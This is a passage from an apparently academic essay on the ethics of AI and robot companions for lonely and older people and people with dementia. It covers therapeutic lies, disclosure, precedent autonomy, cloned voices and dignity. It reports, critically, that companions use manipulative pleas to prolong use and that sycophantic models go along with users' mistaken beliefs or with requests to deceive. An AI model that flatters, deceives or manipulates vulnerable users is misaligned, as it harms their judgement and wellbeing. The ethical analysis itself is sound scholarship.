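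Saying "I'm glad you called" implies much less feeling than saying "I missed you". Danaher discusses the work of Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, who argue that speakers deceive when they break the norms of a conversation to serve an ulterior motive. Polite conversation has its own norms. A friend who responds to your bad poem by saying you must have put a lot of work into it has evaded the question without breaking those norms. Call-centre staff say they are glad you called even when they aren't, and few callers take it as a report of their feelings. The phrase also puts no pressure on Ruth, whereas "I missed you" suggests that her absence was hard on the speaker.

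Even a polite phrase can mislead someone who hears it often enough. If only her AI companion ever tells Ruth it is glad to hear from her, she may gradually come to believe that someone is waiting for her call. And if the company chose the phrase because it brings people back, the phrase serves the company's interest in having her call.

### Does it help to say that it is a machine?

The obvious remedy is for the companion to disclose that it is AI, as some laws now require. This would correct the belief that led Wongbandue to pack his suitcase, provided that he noticed, understood and remembered the disclosure. But it would be unlikely to work if the character kept insisting that she was real and blushing.

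Disclosure does much less to prevent attachment. Sharkey and Sharkey cite research on people who grew attached to robot vacuum cleaners and remote-controlled bomb disposal robots, which nobody mistakes for living things. In the Harvard experiments on goodbyes, many participants answered a chatbot's pleas politely after using it for 15 minutes. The engineer Matthias Scheutz has proposed that the law require robots to remind users continuously that the robots are machines without emotions. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that this would stop people from becoming attached, and worry that it could spoil the comfort some patients get from a robot pet. They cite no experiment that tests either concern.

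If Ruth knows that her robot feels nothing and its pleas still move her, it is hard to say that it has deceived her. Sparrow would look for an underlying mistaken belief, but the simpler explanation is that some responses do not depend on beliefs. The company may still be exploiting her, because a plea that works on someone who knows it is empty bypasses her judgement. In that case, disclosing that the robot feels nothing answers the objection about deception but not the one about manipulation.

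A company also has more to disclose than the fact that its product is a machine. Ruth may know she is talking to a robot, but not that it stores what she says about her late husband, or that it mentions him because she then talks for longer. On Danaher's account, these concealed facts matter most. A label that says "AI" reveals neither, and may even reassure her that the company has been open with her.

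Disclosure, like consent, fails when the user forgets it. A companion could repeat the disclosure every day, but a woman with dementia who has come to think of the robot as a friend may then learn every day that her friend does not exist. Carers face the same difficulty when a resident keeps asking for a husband who has died, and some choose to lie.

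## May a companion mislead a person with dementia for that person's good?

Suppose a widow with dementia asks when her husband will be home. If someone tells her that he died nine years ago, she may grieve as if hearing it for the first time, forget within minutes and ask again. Lying usually wrongs people by withholding a truth they could use. But she cannot remember this truth long enough to use it, and hearing it hurts her each time.

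Dementia doesn't remove a person's judgement all at once. Decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a choice, varies with the decision and the time. A man may be able to say whether he wants a robot cat on his lap but unable to judge whether a company should store his conversations, and he may be able to make a decision at breakfast that he can't make by evening. A rule that let companions lie to "people with dementia" would cover many who can still understand the truth and want to hear it. For *To Lie or Not to Lie*, Casey, Lynch and colleagues (2020) held focus groups with 14 people with memory problems and 18 carers. Everyone rejected lying intended to deceive, though participants accepted a "good lie" or "white lie" in some circumstances.

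### What carers already do

Carers lied to people with dementia long before companion robots existed. A therapeutic lie is a falsehood that a carer tells to spare the person distress or make care possible. *Fake bus stops for persons with dementia?* cites research finding that more than 90% of carers occasionally lie to the person they look after.

In *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies*, Murray, Thompson and colleagues (2024) recorded 250 lies by 63 staff during 338 hours on two hospital wards in north-east England. The lead researcher worked as a nurse on the wards. They counted anything short of the whole truth as a lie, including mild cases such as calling a retired ship's engineer "Boss". One patient kept asking for their mother, and a healthcare assistant replied warmly that she was at home and fine. The patient seemed satisfied and stopped asking. Another patient refused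 painkillers until an irritated nurse claimed that the patient's daughter had rung to insist on them. The patient later spat them out. The researchers concluded that lies can help, and that patients' reactions depended more on the carer's motive and manner than on the words.

In *Care That Matters*, Staller, Hillborg and colleagues (2026) observed ten assistant nurses for 70 hours in two Swedish nursing homes. One resident, dressed to leave, asked where her husband was. The assistant nurse said he was at the cottage with their son. He had died several years before, but the family did not want to tell her, and staff felt they had no choice but to keep up the story. Another resident believed she could go home once workmen had repaired some water damage, but the house now belonged to someone else. She came to doubt her own perceptions. According to Staller and colleagues, such lies made residents'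 symptoms worse.

The two studies differ partly in what they observed. Murray and colleagues mostly recorded patients' immediate reactions, while the worst damage in Sweden came from stories that staff had to maintain. Neither study compared lying with telling the truth under controlled conditions, and staff may have lied most to residents who were already most distressed. Still, a single soothing answer looks much safer than a story that everyone around the person has to keep up.

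Other practices involve less outright lying. Carers who use validation respond to the feeling behind a mistaken belief without correcting it. In doll therapy, a resident looks after a baby doll. Some relatives record messages for staff to play when a resident is upset. Some German nursing homes have put up fake bus stops where residents who want to leave can sit and wait.

Advice to carers depends on the stage of the illness. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (Cox, Cheong and Ooi, 2023) explains that in early dementia carers should help people keep track of reality, for instance by mentioning the date or relatives' names, but that such reminders can cause distress later in the illness. An inquiry by the Mental Health Foundation, a British charity, concluded that carers should start from the truth and lie only as a last resort. Supporters of doll therapy argue that the person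 has a right to choose the doll, while critics find it infantilising.

The strictest guidance concerns invented settings such as the bus stops. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (Kolb, 2026) describes a 2019 position paper by MDS, then the medical advisory body of Germany's health insurers. MDS accepted an invented setting only if it eased distress or improved wellbeing for a particular person in a particular situation, nothing else suitable was available, and saving staff work was not the main purpose. It rejected standard schemes applied to everyone and asked staff to keep reviewing each case.

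### The case for letting a robot lie

If a good carer sometimes lies, a robot that does a carer's job might have to lie too. In *Robot lies in health care* (2015), Andreas Matthias argues that robot deception is sometimes permissible and in some cases "morally indicated", meaning there is positive moral reason for it. He worries that deception erodes trust and, with it, people's control over their lives. In Cox and colleagues' summary, he requires a robot's lie to serve the patient's best interests, increase the patient's autonomy, cause no harm and be transparent.

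The autonomy condition is hard to meet because lies normally take choices away. A lie could meet it by calming someone enough to do something she wants, such as eat supper with her neighbours. The transparency condition seems to rule out deception altogether, because a person who recognises a lie isn't deceived by it. In dementia care, the condition makes most sense if it means being open with the person beforehand, while she can still understand, or with a relative or doctor who looks after her interests.

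Cox and colleagues are more cautious. They point out that a robot would have to judge who can still cope with the truth, and that therapeutic lies tend to stop working, so the robot would need the freedom to invent new ones. They also note that carers sometimes deceive people because they are short of time. This is a weak excuse for a human and a weaker one for a robot, since people buy robots partly to save carers time. Cox and colleagues do not say whether particular techniques are acceptable. They advise only that robots should act to improve people's emotional and physical wellbeing.

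### A widow asks for her husband

Ruth, the hypothetical widow of the earlier sections, now has moderate dementia and still lives at home with her companion. When she asks when her husband will be home, it could reply in four ways:

| Reply | Example | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | "He died nine years ago, Ruth." | It is true, and she may want to know | She may grieve afresh and then forget |
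| Diversion | "Shall we put some music on?" | It states nothing false | It ignores her question |
| Asking about him | "You're thinking of him. Tell me about him." | It is true and answers her longing | It may stir up painful memories |
| Playing along | "He'll be home later." | It may calm her at once | It is false, and she may wait up or go out to look for him |

Correction is right more often than the scene suggests. If Ruth half remembers the funeral and asks, "He's dead, isn't he?", she wants confirmation, and denying it could make her distrust her own mind, as happened to the Swedish resident. But if she is cheerfully laying the table for two, her question gives no reason to tell her that he died.

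Asking Ruth about her husband is usually the best first reply, but the question must not imply that he is alive, as "What does he like for supper?" does. Even a carefully worded question can go wrong. The Swedish assistant nurses avoided reminiscence with residents whose past contained trauma, and if a companion's only information is that Ruth was married, it can't determine whether she misses her husband or feared him.

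Diversion is the obvious next step, and the assistant nurses used it constantly, offering coffee, laundry to fold or a walk with a dog. A companion has fewer options, though it can play music or ring Ruth's daughter. Diversion can raise ethical problems too. Cox and colleagues describe a study of Norwegian nursing homes that classed it as "informal restraint" when staff showed residents photographs to get them through a wash they would otherwise resist. Ethicists disagree about whether an outright lie needs more justification than leaving something out, and *Justifying Clinical Deception* argues against the view that it does. For Ruth, changing the subject has the practical advantage that she isn't left waiting for a made-up appointment.

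Playing along would therefore rarely meet Matthias's conditions. It might serve Ruth's interests if she were frantic and nothing else had worked. But it could easily cause harm, because someone who expects her husband may unlock the front door, and a chatbot on a tablet, unlike a carer in the room, would not see her put on her coat. It would hardly increase her autonomy, and it would be transparent only if her family knew. *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia* raises a more basic objection, that deceiving people with robots is hardly ever justified because more help from care staff is a better alternative. That is true where such help exists, but Ruth may have none at three in the morning. A brief lie could then be the kindest option, provided that someone who knows her has agreed to it in advance.

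### Earlier values or present happiness?

Ruth may have had firm views on such lies before she became ill. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gives such earlier views great weight. He thinks we respect people's choices, even bad ones, because choosing lets people shape their lives by their own values. He rejects the explanation that people always know what is good for them, since we let smokers smoke even when they themselves think they should stop. In his view, someone with mild dementia whose choices are fairly stable can still shape her life in this way, but someone with serious dementia cannot. The decisions she made while competent therefore keep their authority, even if they contradict what she wants now, a principle Dworkin calls "precedent autonomy".

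Dworkin gives the example of a Jehovah's Witness who has formally refused blood transfusions. After an accident leaves him deranged, the man begs for one. Dworkin argues that giving him the blood violates his autonomy, even though he is asking for it, if he would be appalled on recovering his senses. Dworkin later applied the idea to Margo, a woman with advanced dementia. *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (Bae, 2018) recounts that a medical student who visited her described her as "one of the happiest people I have known". Dworkin imagined that Margo had once signed an instruction refusing all but palliative treatment if she developed dementia. He holds that doctors must follow it to respect her autonomy.

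The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagrees with Dworkin. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a patient's earlier instructions that would hasten death if the patient can still enjoy life. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she adds that healthy people tend to overestimate how miserable illness will make them. Patients often adapt, forget the values behind their instructions and come to care about other things. Dworkin can accept all of this and still say that a competent person is entitled to decide how her whole life should go, including its last years.

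Dworkin's and Dresser's arguments also apply to companions, though neither was writing about them and the stakes are lower. Suppose Ruth wrote at 75 that nobody should let her think a machine loves her, and now smiles whenever the robot greets her. Dworkin's view implies that her family should at least stop the pretence, while Dresser's implies that they should look at how she is now and let her keep what she enjoys. If instead Ruth agreed to the robot in advance and now shouts at it, Dresser would have them remove it. Dworkin would say that her earlier consent still expresses her autonomy, but he accepts that carers may have other good reasons to remove it, such as her distress.

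Dworkin's theory also supports companies less than it may seem to, because it requires a decision the person actually made in the past with the present circumstances in mind. A guess based on their character is not enough. Ruth's early consent to a companion would therefore not cover being told, years later, that her dead husband is on his way. Surveys cannot replace her own decision either, including the one by Berridge and colleagues in which most older people disliked the idea of mistaking a companion for a human.

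Dresser's evidence about bad predictions is more relevant to whether Ruth should have a companion than to whether it may lie to her. A woman may say she never wants to be fooled even if she expects she would be perfectly happy, so her statement need not be a prediction that she would be unhappy.

### What professionals think

Wangmo, Lipps and colleagues (2019), in *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology*, interviewed 20 doctors, researchers and other professionals who work with dementia, half of them in Switzerland and the rest in Italy and Germany. Most favoured advance directives for technology, in which people record while still well which devices they would accept. They also proposed watching for agitation or discomfort later and treating either as a reason to withdraw that consent. One participant asked what would happen if a robot failed to detect that a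 patient disliked it.

The same group disagreed about robot animals. One doctor, who claimed to be "unbelievably honest", felt that using them deceived patients and connected this with dignity. Another interviewee saw no ethical problem as long as the person felt comfortable and the robot did not replace people.

Staff in Irish nursing homes worried less. *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* (Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 12 care professionals and 10 managers from eight homes. Most supported going along with residents who believed a robot cat was real, and some thought the belief was good for residents. One resident with little speech left could still answer questions about how the cat was feeling. But another kept getting up to fetch it milk, although she could not walk safely alone, and grew irritated when staff stopped her. A few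 homes had to wean residents off a robot that was disrupting their day. One professional wanted staff to introduce the cat as a robot as far as possible, because a resident who thought it was real might start to worry that it never ate.

Only seven of the 22 had used a robot pet with residents, and the others were judging from experience of care and a five-minute video. The public may be just as relaxed about deception. *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people* (Bradwell, Winnington and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 67 visitors to a science exhibition, average age 28, after they had handled such robots. Only four mentioned deception when asked an open question about ethical concerns. These are the views of people who would supply the robots rather than people who would be misled by them. They also concern a robot that purrs, where a nurse still decides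 whether to call it a kitten and can stop doing so if a resident becomes upset.

### What language models add

A carer who goes along with a mistaken belief has usually judged it harmless. But a companion built on a language model produces its own replies, and a sycophantic model may go along with whatever the user believes. Agreement may comfort Ruth when she says that her husband is at work, but if she says that her daughter is stealing from her, it could turn her against the person who looks after her.

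Kolb's experiment shows how easily the wording of a request can make models less careful about deception. He gave four models five prompts about fake bus stops, ranging from a neutral question to a request for help from an experienced ward manager whose team already supported the idea. Each model answered each prompt five times. A separate run of Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the four models, scored the answers from 0 to 7 on points such as whether they mentioned deception and suggested honest alternatives first. Between the first and last prompts, the average score fell from 7.0 to 4.0 for GPT-5, from 5.2 to 3.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 5.4 to 1.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 6.0 to 0.2 for Mistral Large.

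Some of that fall may not be sycophancy. The last prompt asked for help carrying out a plan, so fewer objections were to be expected, and no human checked the scores. But a ward manager about to deceive residents is the person who most needs to hear the objections. The prompts also came from imaginary staff, so the experiment doesn't show how models answer people with dementia.

Julian De Freitas, who led the Harvard research on manipulative goodbyes, addressed that case in a 2025 comment in *Nature Mental Health*. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Navigating the Promise and Peril of AI Companions for Older Adults*, he warned that agreeable chatbots could reinforce hallucinations and delusions, and that people left to talk to machines might come to see themselves as burdens who don't deserve human company. He also saw benefits, since a companion can listen to the same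 story any number of times and prompt someone to eat or take medicine. He called for trials of the products on sale and for researchers to survey the people who use them, not just other people about those users.

The companion Sunny shows why he asked for such trials. In *Could dementia patients benefit from an AI companion?* (2025), Smith reported that its maker, NewDays, charged $99 a month and advertised that the program could "delay decline", citing more than 500 trials and papers. De Freitas pointed out that humans had led the conversations in those studies, and NewDays had not yet tested its own product. One user, Frank Poulsen, who has mild cognitive impairment, enjoyed talking to Sunny, and his wife liked that it stayed patient when he repeated himself. Their enjoyment is a benefit in itself, but it doesn't show that Sunny delays decline.

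Two papers come closer to real use, but neither settles whether these systems mislead people safely. *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) describes a robot that runs on GPT-4o and has been deployed at several dementia care sites. Before each reply, the software adds the person's history, known emotional triggers and caregivers' preferences to the model's instructions. These could at least include the fact that Ruth's husband is dead and her daughter's request that the robot not raise the subject. The developers call the resulting conversations clinically safe, but that is their own assessment. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) draws on longer use at home by 26 pairs, each a person with mild cognitive impairment and a care partner, over ten-week periods, but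 their voice assistants predated large language models.

### Imitating a relative's voice

*The friend she needs to call* (Tober, 2026) describes Margaret, who talks every morning about Tommy, a friend from when they were eight, and then says urgently that she must ring him today. Tober, who studies voice-based AI in care facilities in Ottawa, has heard this about thirty times. A company could now use a language model and a cloned voice to answer Margaret's call as Tommy, or to call Ruth as her husband and say that he is running late.

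This goes well beyond playing a relative's recorded message. The daughter chose the words in her recording and knows who will hear them. A cloned voice can say things its owner never said and would have refused to say, such as asking Ruth to stay on the line. For any use of a familiar voice, *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) requires that the voice's owner consent and be able to change or withdraw that consent, and that the listener have a choice. A dead husband can no longer change or withdraw his consent, and Ruth cannot choose to hear an imitation if she believes it is him.

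The same research found that a familiar cloned voice is a weak cue to identity, because listeners notice when it sounds artificial and when it doesn't match the speaker's appearance. The study was not about dementia, and a weak imitation is not necessarily safer. Ruth might half recognise her husband, sense that something is wrong with him, and become more confused, much as the Swedish residents did when they sensed that a story did not fit.

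### When the liar profits from the conversation

A human carer may also gain from a lie, because a calm resident makes for an easier shift, and a care home saves money if it needs fewer staff. MDS therefore rejects fictions that mainly relieve staff. The equivalent for a companion would be a fiction that mainly keeps its user talking.

"He'll be home soon, so tell me about your day while we wait" might soothe Ruth, but it would also keep her talking. Ringing her daughter might soothe her too, but would end the conversation, so training that rewarded the companion for getting more messages would favour the lie. Each time Ruth forgot the answer and asked again, the software would record more use, whereas a nurse hearing the question for the tenth time would want a reply that soothed her for longer.

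Defenders can answer that profit does not make a lie less comforting. Surgeons earn money from operations that patients may still need. If a friend could rightly tell Ruth that her husband will be back later, she is no worse off hearing it from a product. This is a good reply about any single lie. But lying to Ruth was permissible only because someone had judged that it was for her good and that no honest answer would work, and that judgement is less trustworthy when the person or company making it earns more from one answer than from another. Surgeons have the same conflict of interest, which is one reason hospitals keep records and patients seek second opinions, but Ruth is in no position to seek one. Portacolone, Halpern and colleagues (2019), in *Introducing Artificial Companions to Users With Dementia in Unregulated Markets*, warn that users with dementia may not fully understand what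 using these products involves.

*Justifying Clinical Deception* endorses the principle that whoever deceives a patient bears the burden of proof. A company could meet that burden more easily than a nurse in one respect, because software can log every sentence for a relative or doctor to read, while the Swedish staff often left their lies out of residents' records. But the log would show only what the companion said. The company would also have to show that someone with no stake in how much Ruth uses the companion had approved the lie for her in particular, and that her extra messages played no part in training the companion to tell it. Without that evidence, the companion may not tell Ruth the lie, even if her daughter might rightly do so.

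## What does dignity require of companion technology?

A companion could avoid both manipulation and deception and still treat its user badly. Suppose Ruth, the hypothetical widow, has no dementia, knows her robot is a machine and enjoys its company, and the manufacturer does not exploit her. But every morning the robot asks in a sing-song voice whether she has been a good girl and taken her tablets. Or suppose it speaks to her as it would to any adult, but she has it only because the county stopped paying for a carer's weekly visit. Many people would say that either arrangement fails to respect Ruth's dignity, even if she is content with it.

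Supporters of care robots also appeal to dignity, arguing for instance that a machine can spare someone the embarrassment of needing another person's help with incontinence. *Dignity, Robots and Care for the Elderly*, a case study from the European research project SHERPA, concludes that appealing to dignity does little to settle the dispute, since both sides can use it to strengthen their case. That conclusion may be premature, because the two sides could mean different things by the word.

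### Four kinds of dignity

The Swedish philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt distinguishes four kinds of dignity, and a large European study of dignity and older people used his scheme as its philosophical basis. *Dignity in the care of older people* (Gallagher, Li and colleagues, 2008) describes the four kinds for nurses. The last column of this table applies them to AI companions.

| Kind of dignity | What it rests on | Can a person lose it? | What a companion could do to it |
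|---|---|---|---|
| Merit | Rank, office or achievement | Yes, for example by losing an office | Little, beyond addressing a retired judge too familiarly |
| Moral stature | A person's character and conduct | Yes, by acting badly | Little, unless it encourages its user to act badly |
| Identity | Self-respect, independence and a sense of who one is | Yes, when others humiliate her or treat her as an object | A great deal, by talking down to her or taking over her decisions |
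| Equal human worth, which Nordenfelt calls *Menschenwürde* | Being human | No | Nothing, though people can fail to respect it when they supply the companion |

The scheme shows how we can consistently say both that everyone has a dignity nobody can take away and that concentration camp guards robbed prisoners of theirs. The guards attacked the prisoners' dignity of identity, and this was monstrous because the prisoners had the same human worth as anyone else.

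Dignity of identity is probably the most important of the three kinds of dignity that people can lose in old age or illness, according to *Dignity in the care of older adults living in nursing homes*. It is also the kind a companion is most likely to affect, because the companion talks to its user all day about her habits, health and past.

Laitinen, Niemelä and Pirhonen (2019), in *Demands of Dignity*, argue that human dignity imposes duties on people, but for robots it sets only standards for how they ought to be. A robot cannot be disrespectful in the way a rude nurse can, so if Ruth's robot talks to her as if she were four, the people who wrote its persona, trained its model or chose it for her have failed in a duty.

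### Is it degrading to earn money from loneliness?

Immanuel Kant held that we can exchange anything that has a price for something of equal value, but that a person has a dignity beyond price. He concluded that nobody may treat a person merely as a means.

The word "merely" matters, because people use one another as means all the time. An optician earns a living from other people's poor sight without degrading them. On a common reading of Kant's rule, we should ask whether a person could agree to how others are using her if she understood it. Ruth could agree to pay $40 a month for conversation and reminders. But she bought the robot to be less lonely, so she could not sensibly agree to a design that draws her away from her friends to keep her paying.

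Some critics think AI companions as a whole fail Kant's test. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that AI companions promise intimacy, but their structure rules out a genuinely reciprocal relationship that respects the user's autonomy. *LLM friends are hostile scaffolds in the age of loneliness* (2026) calls such products "hostile" because they undermine their users' overall interests and serve those of a company that profits from loneliness.

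But that second charge depends on the factual claim that the products leave their users worse off. Opticians would also be exploiting their customers if glasses made eyesight worse. Kant's rule therefore does not condemn every sale to a lonely person, but it does condemn some decisions a company might make afterwards. Suppose Ruth joins a choir and talks to her robot half as much. A company that sends her more prompts to win her back is treating her loneliness as an asset to protect, whereas a company that respects her will count the change as a success.

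Kant based dignity on the capacity to reason and set one's own ends, so it is uncertain what dignity someone with advanced dementia has under his theory. An account of dignity in care has to include people with that condition.

### Kitwood on personhood in dementia

In *Dementia Reconsidered* (1997), the British psychologist Tom Kitwood defined personhood as a standing that other people confer on someone within a relationship, by giving her recognition, respect and trust. This standing does not depend on her ability to reason, so a woman who no longer knows what year it is remains a person as long as those around her treat her as one. Kitwood also thought that brain damage alone did not explain her decline, and that other people's behaviour could speed or slow it. That claim is hard to test, because people who are declining fast may also attract worse treatment.

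Kitwood drew up a list of 17 practices that undermine personhood, and called them "malignant social psychology". He did not think that the carers who engaged in them were malicious. Most meant well and had picked up the habits of the place where they worked. Several items on his list could also describe a companion:

| Practice | What Kitwood meant by it | How it could happen with a companion |
|---|---|---|
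| Treachery | Deceiving someone in order to distract, manipulate or control her | It says her dead husband is on his way, so that she will sit down |
| Infantilisation | Treating her as an insensitive parent might treat a small child | It praises her in a nursery voice for finishing her lunch |
| Disempowerment | Not letting her use abilities she still has | It rings her sister for her when she can still dial the number |
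| Outpacing | Giving information or choices too fast for her to follow | It offers three activities in one breath and takes her silence as a refusal |
| Invalidation | Failing to acknowledge what she feels | It answers her crying with a joke |

Treachery is the hardest of these to apply, because many therapeutic lies would count. A lie that gets a resident into the shower is plainly treachery. Kitwood's description fits less clearly when a brief lie ends a panic after nothing else has worked, since the liar is not trying to get the person to do anything. But he listed treachery as a harm, so a company could hardly cite him in support of a companion that lies routinely.

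A companion would probably avoid some of the other practices on Kitwood's list more reliably than people do. Exhausted carers can slip into mocking, accusing or ignoring someone, but a robot doesn't become exasperated when Ruth tells the same story for the ninth time.

A robot can be patient with Ruth without recognising her as a person. On Kitwood's definition, only someone who can regard her as a person can confer personhood on her, and nothing suggests that a robot does so when it greets her by name. At most, it can help her keep up relationships with people who can recognise her as a person.

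Kitwood's account also implies that a man whom nobody visits has less personhood than his popular neighbour, because it makes personhood depend on other people. Yet the unvisited man seems to have a stronger claim on our attention. Nordenfelt's equal human worth avoids this problem, because the man has it whether or not anyone notices him. Kitwood's list is therefore more useful for identifying what degrades people than for explaining why they matter.

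### Does dignity add anything to autonomy?

The American bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in a 2003 editorial in the *BMJ* that medical ethics could do without the word "dignity". She holds that it means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy, which in medicine means specific duties such as obtaining informed consent and protecting confidentiality. According to the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics*, she argues that people who demand death with dignity are asking for control over decisions about life-sustaining treatment, and could simply ask for that. She regards the word as a slogan when it does not stand in for a clearer principle.

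Many complaints about AI companions become clearer in Macklin's terms. If a robot records Ruth's conversations with her doctor, it breaches her confidentiality. If her son installs it over her objections, he has ignored her refusal.

Other philosophers reply that respecting someone's worth differs from respecting her autonomy. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* points out that if the two were the same, a person who chose to become a slave would lose no dignity. Macklin's view also has difficulty with people who have little autonomy. *Dignity as recognition respect*, which discusses three gravely ill infants, argues that even someone who cannot act autonomously can have dignity. For example, an aide who jokes about a resident's body in front of her does wrong even if the resident can no longer understand the words or make choices that the aide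 could override.

Of the replies to Macklin, Barclay's *Dignitarian medical ethics* (2017) is the most useful for judging AI companions. According to BioEdge's *‘Human dignity’ is not ‘useless’*, Barclay agrees with Macklin that the idea of intrinsic dignity is useless, but defends dignity as a kind of social status. On this view, people have dignity when others follow the norms for treating one another as equals, and lack it when others routinely treat them as inferiors. A doctor who gets an old woman's valid consent but talks about her to her son as if she weren't there has respected her autonomy without treating her as an equal.

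### Two contented users

The robot that calls Ruth a good girl tells her nothing false, and she can switch it off. Macklin could answer that if Ruth dislikes this, the company should respect her wishes, and if she doesn't mind, nobody has wronged her. Many older people do mind. Gallagher and colleagues report that when the British Department of Health asked the public and health professionals about dignity in 2006, one of the ten most common concerns was staff calling people "love", "dear" or "poppet".

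But the answer fails even if Ruth likes the baby talk. Her sister can call her "poppet" without insulting her because they have known each other for seventy years. The robot uses baby talk because someone decided that old people should be spoken to that way, and would have given a forty-year-old customer a different voice. Entwistle and colleagues, writing about disrespect in health care, describe it as a failure to relate to people as equals. It can be unintentional, and small slights count. Ruth's consent does not remove the assumption about her age from the design, and thousands of other people who have not consented hear the same voice.

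Barclay's standard can be hard to apply. Equals talk to one another in different ways, and a robot that always used Ruth's title and surname might seem cold to her. A company could start with the manner it would use with any adult and ask each user how she would like to be addressed.

The robot that replaced a carer's visits raises a different problem. Ruth agreed to have it, but nobody asked her whether she would rather keep the visits. Informed consent protects people from treatment they do not want, but does not normally entitle them to a service. In a British case, Elaine McDonald, a former ballerina who had had a stroke, lost her appeal against a decision to refuse her a night-time carer. She said that living with dignity meant knowing she would have help to reach the toilet at night. She complained that the authorities were refusing something they owed her, not that they had imposed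 something without her consent.

Macklin could reasonably call this a question of justice. In both cases "equality" or "justice" would do as well as "dignity", so we may not need the word "dignity". But autonomy alone cannot explain what has gone wrong in either case.

### Sharkey's test: what can the person do and be?

In *Robots and Human Dignity*, Amanda Sharkey (2014) looked for a definition of dignity that could be used to assess care robots. She found that lists of different kinds of dignity overlap too much to serve as a test, and turned instead to the capability approach, a theory of justice concerned with what people are actually able to do and be.

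The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's version of the capability approach lists ten capabilities: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, use of the senses and imagination, emotions, practical reason, affiliation with others, a relationship with nature, play, and control over one's environment. A life worthy of human dignity requires a minimum level of each. People with dementia have the same claim to them as anyone else and may need more help to reach the minimum.

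A capability is an opportunity, which a person may choose not to use. In an example that Nussbaum takes from the economist Amartya Sen, someone who is fasting and someone who is starving eat equally little, but only the person fasting could eat. Similarly, a woman who has a robot because nobody will come has lost a capability, while a woman who turns down a carer's visit because she prefers her robot has not, even though the two may spend identical days.

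Sharkey applied the list to robots that help with physical tasks, robots that monitor people and companion robots, and found benefits and risks in all three. A robot pet can reduce people's anxiety, prompt conversations, and give them something to play with and become attached to. She repeats an account from Takanori Shibata, who developed the robot seal Paro, of a woman with dementia who had not spoken for more than a year. The woman pulled the robot towards her, stroked it and began to talk about the farm where she grew up. Afterwards she communicated a little more with staff and relatives. This is an anecdote from the robot's inventor, but it illustrates what Sharkey means by widening a person's capabilities.

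The same robot can also narrow a resident's capabilities. Staff may assume that it meets her need for company and stop sitting with her. Someone who plays with a robot seal because there is nothing else to do may feel humiliated, which damages what Nussbaum calls the social bases of self-respect. Sharkey also warns that care workers with little training may think less of a resident they see talking to a toy.

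Nussbaum's theory gives critics a reason not to take Ruth's contentment at face value. People who live with few options often lower their hopes to match, which philosophers call adaptive preference. Ruth may say that the robot is company enough because she has stopped expecting anyone to visit. But an outsider could use this argument to dismiss almost anything an older person says she likes. It is safer to use it to justify offering Ruth more options than taking the robot away.

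Sharkey acknowledges weaknesses in the approach. Nussbaum's list does not explicitly include privacy, which older people constantly bring up when they discuss dignity. It gives the right to seek work the same weight as friendship, although seeking work probably matters less at 85. Nussbaum also generally refuses to trade one capability against another, whereas families often have to. A robot that stops a man with mild dementia from leaving the house at night restricts his movement, but it may let him go on living at home.

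Nussbaum's list of capabilities does not distinguish real relationships from simulated ones. Sharkey imagines an old woman who has had no visitors for days and tells her robot seal that it gives her life some meaning. The list includes attachment to things as well as to people, so the woman's bond with the seal seems to count towards her dignity. Sharkey suggests that the list may need to change, and that we may have to insist on a right to care from human beings, "at least some of the time".

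### "Against Imaginary Friends"

Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that the comfort a robot gives depends on deception. *Against Imaginary Friends*, a later paper by Robert Sparrow and colleagues, argues more broadly that designing social robots for the care of older people is inherently disrespectful to them (presented in Monash University's *AI imaginary friends no substitute for human connection*, 2026). Because the objection is to designing such robots at all, evidence that a particular user is happy or not deceived would not answer it.

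Sparrow gives two main grounds. First, companion robots are supposed to make up for a shortage of care workers, yet each interaction with a robot is "one less opportunity" to interact with a human being. Second, Sparrow sees a double standard, because companies and governments promote digital companions as an answer to an ageing population, though people would not think them desirable for the young.

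The first ground applies only if a person would otherwise have come. The robot takes a carer's place if it speaks to Ruth at a time when the carer used to visit, but at four in the morning there would usually have been no one with her. Whether companions reduce human contact overall is a question for evidence, and Sparrow and colleagues' use of the word "inherently" suggests that they do not mean to rest their case on the answer.

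The double standard is a better argument, but it isn't conclusive. In the Pew survey, adults under 30 were several times more likely than those over 65 to use chatbots for companionship, and companies clearly want their business. Sparrow can reply that many people find this alarming, and that no public agency has a policy of sending machines to lonely students. New York's Office for the Aging sends them to people whose average age is 83. If officials consider a machine an adequate response to loneliness only when people are old, they are treating older people's need for human company as less important.

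Sparrow and colleagues also point out that digital companions cannot offer touch and may leave fewer opportunities for mutual aid. Losing chances to help others directly affects a person's dignity. A neighbour who visits Ruth may need a recipe or someone to complain to, and Ruth can help with either. Her robot can only simulate needing her, so in that relationship she is always the one who receives help.

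None of this shows that every such design is disrespectful. Suppose engineers work with a group of widowers who want a machine to talk to in the evenings, build what they ask for and sell it to adults of any age. The engineers do not seem to have insulted anyone. The charge of disrespect is much more plausible when a government buys companions in place of care. Sparrow himself warns that they could become "a cheap substitute" and let governments avoid their responsibilities, which is an objection to a policy rather than to a machine.

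### The case for letting people choose

Defenders of companions can argue that the critics themselves fail to treat older people as equals. Denying a competent 84-year-old woman a talking robot because it might be beneath her is paternalism, which means overriding someone's choice for their own good, and nobody proposes to do the same to a 40-year-old man.

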